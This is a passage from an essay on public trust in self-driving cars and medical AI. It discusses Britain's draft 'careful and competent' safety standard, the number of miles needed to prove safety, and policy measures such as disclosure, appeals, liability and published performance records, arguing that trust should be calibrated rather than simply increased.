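Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and at making roads safer with these vehicles than without them. The law doesn't use the average driver or the public's stated demand as its benchmark.

The government's draft principles, published in June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), set the minimum at the level of careful and competent drivers. The department rejected a higher standard because nobody had defined one that regulators could measure, and because extra requirements could delay the cars and their safety benefits. It also wanted to match international rules. That same month, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation on fully automated driving, which requires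 cars to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

This is a higher standard than matching the average driver. In the example of the ten drivers, a car twice as safe as average would only just meet the British standard. The standard also addresses part of Fischhoff's objection, because a careful driver who switches shouldn't face more risk than before. The sixth of the ten draft principles also covers people outside the car. It says that vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, which would count against the car that saved passengers at the expense of pedestrians.

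The principles describe how a car should behave and don't set a maximum number of crashes. For example, a car should predict hazards and act in ways other road users understand. The department considered a numerical target but thought early British services would be too small to show whether a car had met it.

A rough calculation supports this. Americans die on the road at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles. Even a fleet that killed nobody would have to drive about 500 million miles before we could be 95% confident that its death rate was at most half that (3 ÷ 0.6 × 100 million). Showing that it was at most a fifth would take about 1.25 billion miles, more than four times as far as Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. A government that demanded proof of fivefold safety before allowing the cars on the road would be demanding evidence that can only be collected by driving them on the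 road.

The department judges cars by their behaviour, assuming that if each car behaves like a careful driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. But a car could pass every test and still have a rare fault that nobody thought to test for, so the fleet needs monitoring after approval. The Act requires the government to publish a report on the cars' performance every year.

The principles are not yet final. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027. Salisbury (2026) reports in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* that MPs debated the rules on 25 November and that a minister confirmed regulators would monitor cars after approval. The Institute of the Motor Industry complained that the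 draft sets no standard of competence for the people who repair and recalibrate the cars.

Britain's minimum safety standard for self-driving cars may not be enough to persuade most people to ride in one. In the UK survey, 37% were willing to use a self-driving car as safe as a careful and competent driver, which is the level the standard requires. That rose to 57% if the car was slightly safer and about three quarters if it was much safer. But the law doesn't force anyone to ride, and over a third of people would benefit while the others waited for more evidence.

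People seem to demand much less than a fivefold improvement when the question is about society. Suraci reports that in a second survey, support for introducing the cars widely almost doubled if they would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10%, compared with no change.

### Answering objections that safety doesn't answer

Some objections would remain even if the machine made fewer mistakes. A patient may accept that surgical software is accurate and still resent having no choice about its use. Governments can adopt measures that address such objections directly, but there is much better evidence that people want these measures than that the measures change anyone's mind.

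Letting people opt in or out answers the complaint that someone else has imposed the risk. This works for a taxi passenger or a patient, but not for a pedestrian, who can't opt out of other people's cars. The alternative also has to be realistic. If patients who refuse the software wait six months longer for surgery, few have much of a choice. The evidence that choice increases acceptance is weak, because the effects of choice and control can't be separated in ratings of older hazards, and the medical experiments varied who made the decision but not whether patients could decline.

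Disclosure removes the objection to secrecy, and people can't opt out of something they don't know about. Consumer Reports' *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions* reports that 83% of 2,022 US adults surveyed in May 2024 said they would want to know what information about them an AI had used to decide whether they got a job interview. A hospital that wants patients' consent should tell them it uses AI, even though disclosure can lower acceptance. In some experiments, patients thought less of doctors who used AI.

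Explaining how a self-driving car's software works may do less than expected to reassure people who see it as a black box. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), researchers held workshops with 84 people in England and Scotland and asked which kind of evidence they would trust most to show that a self-driving car was safe. Only six chose a clear explanation of how the system works and handles risk, while 35 chose independent certification or audits. The draft British safety principles leave out explainability because the department thinks other rules can deal with it better.

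Explanations may be more useful to someone who has just lost a job or a home, because they can reveal that the software used the wrong facts. Consumer Reports describes tenants who sued screening companies after landlords rejected them because the software had confused them with people who had criminal records and similar names. A right to correct data addresses the fear of being treated as somebody else, and 91% of Americans in the survey wanted it for hiring. Unlike disclosure, correction can also prevent a mistake from happening again, but people need disclosure to find out what information the software used about them.

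Appeals address the objection that a decision is final, and they can fix errors that have nothing to do with wrong data. But they only help people who use them. Suppose software wrongly refuses treatment to 50 patients and one in five of them appeals. Even if every appeal succeeds, 40 patients still go without treatment, and they may be the sickest or least confident. If patients know this, the right to appeal may not reassure them much. The experiments with HealthComp didn't offer an appeal, so they don't show whether one would have made the machine more acceptable.

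Making a named company or hospital liable answers the worry that nobody will take the blame. It also answers one of Fischhoff's criticisms of cost-benefit analysis, because those who benefit would actually have to compensate the people they harm. The British draft makes a regulated body responsible for ensuring that each approved vehicle still meets the standard. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA also wants regulators to keep responsibility and liability clear. Americans were less accepting of uses of AI that they thought reduced accountability, but that correlation doesn't prove that naming someone responsible would make them more accepting.

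Publishing performance records addresses doubts about whether the machine is safer, and this measure has the best evidence behind it. Most people chose HealthComp over a doctor when they saw that it succeeded more often. In the British workshops, real-world safety results were the second most trusted kind of evidence, with 16 votes. Participants distrusted information straight from manufacturers, so someone independent should check the records. Some said that having the data available made them trust the cars more even though they might never look at it, which would be reasonable only if someone else did.

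### More trust or better trust

Companies and governments often treat low trust as a problem to solve. Suraci, for example, suggests using the public's ignorance of road casualties as an opportunity to build support for self-driving cars. Correcting a false belief is fair, but support is a poor measure of success, because people are right to refuse some systems. Lee and See argued that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches what a system can do.

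Here is a hypothetical case in which more trust does harm. Two hospitals have 1,000 patients each, and their doctors make errors in 6% of cases. The first hospital's software errs in 2% of cases and the second's in 12%. Patients choose between the doctor and the software:

| | Choose the 2% software | Choose the 12% software | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 400 | 400 | 128 |
| After a campaign to trust medical AI | 700 | 700 | 134 |
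| After both hospitals publish their records | 700 | 100 | 98 |

The campaign persuades 600 more patients to use software, and the number of errors rises. Publishing the records leaves the number of software users at 800 but moves users towards the better program, preventing 30 errors. A pollster who asked only how many people trusted medical AI would report that the campaign had succeeded and that publishing the records had achieved nothing.

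Zeckhauser and Viscusi similarly thought the government should aim for informed choices about cigarettes, even if some people might still smoke. Someone who cares only about saving lives can object that patients will misread the records and that some will refuse the better program. That is a good reason to present the records clearly and side by side. It may also be a reason to recommend a program that has proved much safer than doctors, but it doesn't justify promoting software that hasn't been shown to be safer.

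The British workshops show how hard it is to tell whether trust is justified. The share of participants who considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for self-driving cars rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. Participants could question experts and discuss real casualty figures, so the change may reflect a better understanding. But they became more accepting once they understood that the benchmark was higher than the average driver, and a graphic presented it as a "golden standard". The researchers also recommended telling the public that it matches only the very best drivers.

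That description is hard to reconcile with the phrase's legal meaning. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes "careful and competent" as the legal benchmark for whether a human is driving safely, which every driver is supposed to meet. If people accept self-driving cars because they expect them to match the country's best drivers, but the cars only meet the standard expected of everyone, the government will have gained support by misdescribing its own rule.
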